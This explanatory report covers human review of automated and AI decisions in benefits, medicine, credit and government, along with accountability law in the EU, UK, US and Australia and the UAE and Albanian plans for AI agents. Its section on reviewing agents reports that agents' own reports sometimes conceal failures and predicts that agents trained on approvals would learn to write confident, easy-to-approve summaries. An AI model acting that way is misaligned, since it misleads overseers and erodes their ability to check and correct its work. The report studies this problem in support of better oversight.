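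Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated it for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the estimates may contain undetected errors.

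The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies also differed in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance. In nearly all the others, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision about the same question, much as an official does when approving a proposed refusal.

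In the earlier housing allowance example, the official phoned the claimant and learned a fact that the software did not have. An official who just rereads the software's screen can add only a second opinion, which may be worse than the software's.

### When review adds errors

Suppose software makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Reviewers check every decision. They correct 30 per cent of the 20,000 wrong ones, or 6,000, but they also overturn 1 per cent of the 980,000 correct ones, which creates 9,800 new errors. The review therefore raises the number of wrong decisions from 20,000 to 23,800.

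Review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × share of wrong decisions caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct decisions overturned

At an error rate of 2 per cent, reviewers must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. In the example they are only 30 times as likely. These figures are invented, but they show how small changes can reverse the result:

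| Change to the example | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 9,800 | 20,000 | 23,800 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions | 12,000 | 9,800 | 20,000 | 17,800 |
| Reviewers overturn 0.5% of correct decisions | 6,000 | 4,900 | 20,000 | 18,900 |
| The system is wrong 10% of the time | 30,000 | 9,000 | 100,000 | 79,000 |
| Reviewers see only 50,000 doubtful cases, of which 10,000 are wrong | 3,000 | 400 | 20,000 | 17,400 |

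If the other two rates stay the same, review corrects as many decisions as it spoils when reviewers catch 49 per cent of the wrong decisions, when they overturn about 0.6 per cent of the correct ones, or when the system is wrong about 3.2 per cent of the time. So review can help while a system is new and unreliable but do harm as the system improves, even if the reviewers work just as well as before.

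The method in the last row of the table gives the fewest errors for a twentieth of the work, but it requires a way to pick out doubtful cases. Appeals are one way, since people who object are more likely to have received a wrong decision and may bring new evidence. However, an office that relies on appeals will miss people who never object, and many people in Australia and Michigan never did. An office could also have a second person check every decision that a reviewer wants to overturn, which would mean 15,800 extra checks in the example.

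Counting errors also gives them all equal weight, although losing a home because of a wrongful refusal is worse than receiving one mistaken payment. In the original example, review would still be worthwhile if each error it corrected did at least 1.64 times as much harm as each error it added.

An office cannot work any of this out from its override rate. The reviewers in the example overturn about 1.6 per cent of decisions, and that figure would be the same whether the overrides were all right or all wrong. To tell the difference, the office has to establish the correct answer in a sample of cases.

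### Do reviewers lose their skill?

In the example, reviewers stay equally good at catching errors, but people may get worse at a task that a system does for them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish clinics where doctors had started using AI for colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel. The AI marks possible polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

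*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that nineteen experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these unaided examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

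The researchers did not assign doctors or patients to the two periods at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed during those months.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, criticize how the fall has been interpreted. They suggest that when AI reliably spots polyps, doctors may move their attention to other parts of the examination, such as making sure the camera can see the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if clinics fail to maintain the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

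Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried in the same exchange of letters. They cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI, and thought that some doctors might be waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed proper trials. They also noted that a loss of skill could distort trials of the AI. If doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working unaided, the AI will seem to help more than it does.

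Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
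|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last, and so no clear evidence that the doctors had lost skill or made lasting gains. But the estimate for experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points, close to the Polish result. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a further study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal.

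It is still uncertain whether using AI for a few months makes doctors worse at finding polyps. These studies also cannot show what happens to staff who have not done a task themselves for ten years, or to new employees who never learned it.

### Does requiring review make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks the usual response to these problems, human oversight, is mistaken. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies that call for it. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and often do both in biased ways.

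He then argues that the requirement does harm. It makes a flawed system seem safe, so an agency can introduce software that it would otherwise have had to justify or abandon. If something goes wrong, the employee who approved the decision is blamed instead of the managers and suppliers who chose the system. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a system, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence shows its planned form of oversight works. He would then let the public examine the agency's case and reject it.

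Utah's refusal to suspend Doctronic's renewals shows how review can justify keeping a system in use. But the doctors' review was also useful because it produced figures on how often they disagreed with the software, which the medical board and others could examine.

There is good evidence that reviewers often fail to catch a system's mistakes, but less evidence that requiring human review leads agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise reject. Without the requirement, some agencies might drop the reviewer and keep the software. Green's proposal prevents this only if somebody has the power to reject a system.

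### Can better design fix review?

The main reply to Green is that reviewers have often worked under bad conditions and would catch more errors under better ones. Some evidence supports this.

More time seems to help reviewers catch mistakes. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2022 that people in a laboratory task were less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion when they had longer to decide. But such experiments give people seconds to decide, under conditions very different from a normal working day.

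Reviewers could also judge a case before seeing the system's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with two other ways of making people think before accepting advice, including having them wait for it. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less.

Results from radiology are less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 36.1 per cent of cases when they saw it before making their own assessment. When they made their own assessment first, they still changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9 per cent of cases. An independent first judgement may be more useful as a record than as a way to prevent errors, because a manager can then see who changed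 their mind and whether they were right to.

Explanations helped in that experiment. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the two rates fell to 17.8 and 17.2 per cent when the radiologists also saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the AI. Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis or on the Dutch police officers' trust. A heatmap may help more because a radiologist can look at the highlighted area and see whether anything is there, whereas an official who reads that a claimant has a "high risk profile" has nothing to check.

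The best evidence on authority and information comes from Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had heard the details of each report and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with their own evidence. The Arkansas nurses also had their own evidence but could not change the result.

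RSNA, the radiologists' society, reports that Dratsch also suggested showing users how probable each AI output is, teaching them how the system produces its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability has to be applied carefully, because a clerk who is blamed only for overriding the system has a reason to stop doing so.

These studies support one claim by Green's critics, that how well people review depends on how an organisation sets up the work. They are weaker evidence that review is worthwhile overall, because most of them measure how often people follow wrong advice, and a more sceptical reviewer will probably also overturn more correct decisions.

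### Reviewing an agent's steps

Review becomes harder when a system takes many steps. Suppose an AI agent handles the housing allowance claim. It opens the claimant's records, writes to her former employer, interprets the reply, calculates her income and stops the payment. If it misread the employer's reply, the calculation can still look correct.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents produce more than a person can meaningfully check. To understand one action, a reviewer may need the agent's plan, the tools it used, the data it sent to them and what came back. The agent's own summary is an unreliable shortcut because agents' reports sometimes conceal failures. In research the paper cites, even experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

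Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. This can lead to approval fatigue, in which people keep approving requests without reading them properly. If an agent asks for ten approvals per claim and handles 100 claims a day, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request needs more than eight hours. In the same time, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each claim as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions in this way, with separate approval for the most consequential ones. Some approvals have to come before the action, because an agent cannot take back a letter it has already sent to the wrong employer.

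They also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers may train an agent on users' approvals, which count the same whether the user was tired or careful. The agent could then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make reviewers check even less. This prediction is plausible, but they have not tested it.

Several of their proposals apply to benefit offices and clinics as well as to agents. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's, regularly do some of the work without AI, and rotate between tasks. Nobody would be allowed to give an approval they benefit from. Managers would also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers notice. An office could use this to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, and could plant correct decisions to measure how often they wrongly overturn those. But reviewers may see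 these tests as surveillance, and managers could misuse the results to judge reviewers' performance.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show they will adapt to agents, because agents act instead of returning documents for a person to judge. They say better logs and explanations will not solve the problem, because somebody still has to pay attention to them. They also reject the idea that better-trained AI will soon make review unnecessary, since the reliability this would require does not yet exist.

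The researchers wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own work, and studies of chatbots. They have not tested whether the proposed measures, alone or together, help people catch an agent's mistakes.

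## Who is accountable when a system decides?

Green feared that when a system went wrong, managers would blame the employee who reviewed its output. If nobody reviewed the case, it may be unclear whether anyone is to blame.

Suppose the office in the housing allowance example refuses the woman's claim automatically because its software counts her final holiday payment as income. No official judged her case. The designer who decided what "income" would include had never heard of her. The company that supplied the software owes her nothing under its contract with the office. The officials, the designer and the company can all truthfully say that they did not refuse her claim.

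A woman who has been refused an allowance may want the reasons, the allowance itself, compensation if she has lost her flat, and perhaps to see someone punished. Philosophers have mostly written about blame, while most of the legal rules concern reasons, corrections and compensation. An office can give her all three without first finding out who was at fault.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias started from the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. With an ordinary machine, someone usually can. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine does not work as the manual describes, and the owner is responsible for misusing it. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its behaviour depends on what it has encountered since, so the manufacturer and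 the owner may both be unable to predict it. Matthias concluded that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

His argument does not fit most of the benefit systems that have caused harm. People wrote the averaging rules behind Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, and anyone who tested them on a few seasonal workers could have seen the problem. Amsterdam's Smart Check comes closer to fitting it, because the model's bias reversed during the pilot and nobody had a good explanation. But the city knew the model would wrongly flag some applicants, even if it could not predict which ones. It could count the mistakes and switch the model off, which is arguably enough control to make the city responsible.

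### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person with little control over an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

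A crumple zone, where a person with little control over a system takes the blame for its failure, can hide a responsibility gap, because an office that has punished a clerk has less reason to ask who chose the software. Removing the crumple zone does not by itself make anyone else accountable. Utah's protection for the doctors named on Doctronic's prescriptions is fair to them, but someone else, in this case the company, then has to answer to an injured patient.

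The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because it depends on how people assign responsibility as they develop and adopt the technology. Some institutions have already assigned it without requiring anyone to predict each error. The chief executives of American brokers must certify their firms' controls on automated orders, and the maker of the LumineticsCore eye test accepts liability for its diagnoses.

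Johnson's reply is convincing for corrections and compensation, since a law can name the organisation that must provide them. It is less complete for blame, because a company can insure itself against claims and treat the payments as a business expense.

### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, makes organisations accountable for automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law allows it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must then at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. In *OQ v Land Hessen*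 (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that Article 22 is a prohibition and protects even people who have never invoked it.

The case began when a lender turned down a German woman, known only as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA had given it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court.

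If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, neither company had to explain the refusal properly, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU avoided this by treating the calculation of the score as itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low.

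SCHUFA therefore had to give people meaningful information about its scoring, and it needed one of the three legal grounds to calculate such scores. The German court doubted that national law provided such a ground, because the law regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

How heavily a lender must rely on a score to meet the test is still uncertain. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges accepted the German court's description of how strong the reliance was. A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, but it is less clear whether one does if an underwriter reviews a third of the applications. The Polish job centre clerks rarely overrode the computer, so similar reasoning might have applied to them. However, the court was partly worried about information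 getting lost between two companies, and a job centre that calculates its own profiles does not have that problem.

OQ complained in October 2018, and the ruling came more than five years later. By its own account, SCHUFA had already erased the disputed score by then.

### What an explanation must contain

A second case settled what a scoring company has to tell people. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on an academic law blog, reports that her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court had already found that the company broke the law by not explaining the assessment, but the court that had to enforce that judgment did not know what to require of the company.

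According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of its ruling, a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet this requirement, because it is neither concise nor easy to understand. It may help to explain how different data would have changed the result.

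In the housing allowance example, the office might explain that it would have approved the claim if the woman's recorded income had been €300 lower. If her holiday payment was €300, she would know at once what to contest, which she probably could not have learned from a copy of the program.

Dun & Bradstreet also could not refuse merely by calling its method a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU added that national law may not contain a general rule denying access to trade secrets.

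Companies can meet this standard fairly easily with a points system. An agency that uses a language model may find it much harder, because it cannot rely on the model's own explanations.

### A letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia faced a similar question about what counts as a decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), but there the person affected wanted the computer's output to stand. He owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. After speaking to both men, a tax officer typed some details into a template, and the computer system produced a letter and sent it without the officer reading it first.

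The letter to Joseph Pintarich said the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest. All three appeal judges thought it naturally meant that this payment would settle his whole debt, which would have saved him about A$318,000. He used the letter to get a bank loan and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter by mistake, and eventually cancelled only part of the interest.

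Pintarich lost his appeal by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision on the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had not reached a conclusion, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much, so the letter expressed a decision that nobody had made. Pintarich also tried to argue that the office was bound by contract or by its promise, but the judges would not let him raise these points so late.

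Duncan Kerr, the dissenting judge, thought the majority's idea of a decision was becoming outdated. He wrote that complex decisions made without human mental processes were "for better or worse, rapidly becoming unexceptional". He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal work and whether people outside the agency would take the letter for a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown its own letters by pointing to what an official had privately intended. He noted that the bank had also relied on the letter.

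The case is weaker evidence about automated decisions than it may seem, because the software only filled in a template and the mistake was much like sending a badly typed letter unread. But software has no mental process, so the majority's test could exclude decisions that software does make. Huggins, in *Addressing Disconnection*, a 2021 article on Australian administrative law, repeats other scholars' warning that this gives agencies a "perverse incentive" to automate fully, since Australia's main judicial review statute covers only decisions. The country's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in the case in October 2018.

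A deeming provision such as section 6A largely removes this danger by legally treating the computer's output as an official's decision. Without one, the majority's test could even help someone who receives an automated demand, because an agency may be unable to enforce a debt that nobody has decided she owes. But she would probably have to go to court to find out, and many people would pay first.

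Huggins identifies two more obstacles. Australia's constitution prevents federal courts from giving advice in advance, so a judge cannot check how an agency has translated a law into code until there is a real dispute. The rule against bias is also hard to apply, because it depends on whether the decision maker had a closed mind or might appear to have one. If the bias comes from a programmer's choice of data, the official who relies on the output may still have an open mind.

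### Challenging a whole system

People cannot appeal if they do not know that a system has judged them. The Dutch government's fraud detection system, SyRI, linked data that different agencies held on people's work, taxes, benefits and housing, and produced a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains that the authorities told people about these reports only if they asked. Between 2008 and 2014, 19 of the 21 completed projects that used SyRI or its predecessors focused on particular neighbourhoods.

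Civil rights groups, two writers and a trade union federation sued the state. They challenged the legislation itself, so they did not have to find a person whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. The Hague District Court accepted that preventing fraud serves the public, but found that SyRI's use was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into private life. It ruled that the legislation had no binding effect. Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, says that the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam and other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

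The SyRI judgment held the state responsible for its choice of system and protected everyone at once. It did not depend on SyRI having made a final decision about anyone, so a similar argument could apply to software that only selects people for investigation. But the court did not review individual investigations, so anyone who had lost a benefit after a risk report would have had to appeal separately.

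### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on organisations before anything goes wrong. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and those that score people's creditworthiness. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must make it possible for a person to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act names automation bias as something that person should know about.

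The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Public authorities must assess the likely effects on people's rights before they start using the system. These rules would stop the supplier and the benefit office from each leaving oversight to the other. However, experiments on reviewers suggest that even trained people will miss many errors.

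A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. This right is broader than Article 22 in that it applies even if an official made the final decision. But it covers only AI systems, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules people have written. So an office that copied Robodebt's averaging would probably not have to follow the high-risk rules, though Article 22 could still apply.

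Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can fine companies that break the high-risk rules up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The Act gives injured people no new right to compensation. A separate proposal would have made it easier for them to prove claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for benefits and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so for now people mostly have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

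### British and American rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows organisations to make significant decisions by computer alone. They must tell the person about the decision, and the person must be able to object, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

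A lender used to need one of three specific grounds to automate loan refusals. Now it usually needs only to provide the safeguards and have an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Customers' rights after a refusal are similar to what they were before, but customers who never object have lost some protection.

The 2025 Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". This could stop an organisation from avoiding the rules by having an employee click "approve" without reading the case. Much depends on what counts as meaningful, and ministers can make regulations about that.

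The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, but federal agencies must follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office on "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who oversee it. Where appropriate, the agency must also give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of them.

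The agency answers mainly to the budget office, and an injured person generally cannot sue it for ignoring an internal instruction. The memorandum does not cover state agencies, such as those that ran MiDAS and the Arkansas care algorithm. People in those states relied on the right to due process, which requires a state to give proper notice and a fair hearing before taking away something they are entitled to.

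### Australia after Robodebt

The royal commission on Robodebt recommended one consistent legal framework for automated decisions. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the commission wanted a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and access to business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. It also wanted a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults and effects on fairness. The government agreed to consider these reforms and began a public consultation in November 2024.

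By October 2026 the Australian government had not introduced the framework for automated decision-making. It has asked the Attorney-General to lead the work as one of five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Her office was still consulting in September 2026, according to a press report republished by Kate Chaney MP (2026).

Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal agencies. The government is preparing its own rules, so it is unlikely to support the bill.

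The Australian government has proposed to automate more decisions. A 2026 bill would allow this in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. Edward Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, and Sacher (2026) argue that the bill has few safeguards for such a sensitive area. They want it to state more clearly which decisions are safe to automate and to add effective oversight and review.

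The news aggregator Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making* quotes wording that would cover decisions involving discretion, evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed". If the quotation is accurate, the bill would address the problem in Pintarich's case by letting a program's output replace the missing mental process. That would make it clear that a decision exists and can be appealed. But discretion offers little protection to someone with unusual needs if nobody exercises it.

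An appeal is also less useful if the reviewer cannot change the result. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) claims that in some current Australian programmes, even a tribunal can only order a new assessment, after which the system decides again. If the mistake is in the system's rules, a second assessment of the same facts will repeat it.

### What a wronged person can get

The rules differ most in whom the organisation has to answer to:

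| | Who must answer | To whom | What a wronged person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR** | The organisation that decides, or a scoring agency that others rely on heavily | The person, data protection authorities, courts | An explanation, human intervention, compensation for proven damage |
| **SyRI judgment** | The Dutch state | Courts | An end to the system, but no review of individual cases |
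| **AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027)** | Providers and deployers | Regulators, and the person if they ask for an explanation | An explanation and a way to complain |
| **UK law** | The organisation that decides | The person, the data protection regulator, courts | Information, human intervention, compensation for proven damage |
| **US memorandum** | Federal agencies | The White House budget office | Human review and an appeal within the agency, where appropriate |
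| **Australian law** | The official whose power the computer uses | Tribunals and courts | Usually a new decision, if the law recognises that there was a first one |

Most of these remedies depend on one person noticing a mistake and pursuing it. The Austrian customer's dispute over a €10 phone contract went to the EU's highest court, which few people would attempt for such a sum. A successful appeal may help nobody else, as happened with Robodebt. Compensation is harder to get than a correction, and Robodebt's victims needed class actions to get it.

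The auditing body that the royal commission recommended could act without waiting for a complaint. It could test how a benefit office's software defines income, find that the software counts holiday pay, and have the office check every refusal based on that definition.

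## Can AI agents run a whole service or organisation?

Lawmakers wrote most of these accountability rules for software that makes one kind of decision. An AI agent could in principle also do the work around the decision, such as answering a claimant's questions, collecting her records, paying her and handling any complaint. Some governments have announced plans for this, and researchers have tested agents in simulated companies and a few real shops. So far, agents have completed simple transactions and run small shops with people's help. There is no published evidence yet of an agent running a whole public service by itself.

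### The UAE's two-year plan

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced one of the most ambitious plans for handing services to AI agents. The government wants to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. It will judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the technology.

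In May the cabinet approved the first list of services to convert, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The cabinet also told each ministry to set up a team with its own targets, and began a programme to train 80,000 employees. Two days later the government launched its first four federal AI agents. According to *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, one supports procurement staff, one helps to verify data in tax audits, one finds information for employees who deal with the public, and one helps technicians fix IT problems. All four seem closer to decision support than to autonomous decision-making.

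The cabinet got a similar system in September. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that 32 AI assistants will analyse policies and laws and give recommendations to ministers, who will still make the decisions.

The first phase of the project consisted of training staff, assessing services and choosing priorities, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian report that credits WAM. The report says that some of the ministries' projects would go ahead in the next phase. In November the cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that a first group of 17 partners joined the platform two days later.

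The public will mostly use the plan's services through Mira, an agent that ministers demonstrated on 23 November. Its first services are due in March 2027, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid witnesses launch of new UAE Government services model* (2026). A resident will be able to ask Mira to renew a passport, check the details it finds, confirm the request and pay. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026) adds that some procedures may still need action from the government body concerned, and that officials expect all government services to be on the platform by the end of 2027.

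The goal seems to have become easier to meet. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the November strategy aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of operations, services and procedures. A case that an official decides after an agent has looked up the rules might count towards this target, but it would hardly be the autonomous decision-making announced in April. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a finance company, thinks that half is achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists, but that trust and accountability still limit full autonomy in complex areas.

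It also matters whether the government counts services or requests. Suppose a ministry offers 100 services, and the ten busiest receive 90 per cent of all requests. If it converts 50 of the others, it meets the target, but agents handle only about 6 per cent of requests. If it converts only the ten busiest, it misses the target by a long way, although agents handle 90 per cent of requests.

Another target is to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90 per cent. This could mean making 90 per cent fewer mistakes, since an office that already gets 95 decisions in 100 right cannot raise that number by 90 per cent. Such an office would get one decision in 200 wrong instead of one in 20. To show this improvement, it would need to know its error rate before it started using agents.

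Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the plan reckless soon after the April announcement. They argued that an agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, that a chain of automated steps hides the cause, and that citizens then have to prove the system wrong. Their evidence comes from older systems, including Robodebt, and they blame an algorithm for Dutch childcare debts that came mostly from the law. Their objection to rewarding officials for speed does not depend on those cases, because a minister assessed on fast adoption has a reason to launch a weak system and little reason to report that it failed.

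### What already runs in the emirates

Most of the UAE agents that already complete transactions belong to individual emirates, not the federal government. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) gives several examples. In July, Ajman announced that it had used an AI agent to renew a trade licence. The agent notifies the business before the licence expires, arranges with the municipality to renew the tenancy contract if necessary, and renews the licence. In Dubai, an assistant is meant to let a driver pay outstanding fines and renew a car's registration in one conversation. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments.

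These services are useful, and they resemble Dutch child benefit, where a computer could decide most applications because the facts were already on file. Some of them may not need an agent. For example, a licence that renews on a fixed date if the fee is paid needs only a hand-coded rule, which Rystrøm and colleagues classify separately from agents.

Automated services are also hard to count from official figures. Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 share a framework for reconciling payments, so much of the change may come from automating one task they have in common. TAMM processes 95 per cent of requests "using AI", but this could mean anything from sorting a message to issuing a permit.

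Savings are similarly unclear. The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (2026) quotes the industry minister as saying AI saves his department about 14,600 staff hours a year. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, that is the work of about eight people. The figure comes from the minister himself and covers AI in general, so it does not measure what agents save.

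### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped Albanians obtain documents from the government's online portal. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister for public procurement. He said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would oversee it, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek news report.

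The opposition called Diella's appointment unconstitutional. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that the government did not intend to leave procurement to Diella alone.

More than a year later, people still make the decisions. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026) reported that procurement would start using AI that autumn, while Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister was aiming for the autumn of the following year. When Rama presented a new system of central purchasing in November, he said that technology would support every stage but people would still make the decisions, according to Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

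Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement tasks. He says in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that people with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, contrary to the first statements about Diella. This is an improvement, because a losing bidder needs to see how the winner was chosen. But Albania has no results yet from AI-awarded tenders, so nobody can say whether Diella reduces corruption or saves money.

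Even a program that compares bids fairly might not stop a corrupt tender, because officials can favour a company before any bids arrive. They can write requirements that only one firm meets, or set the budget too high. The program will then choose the firm the officials wanted.

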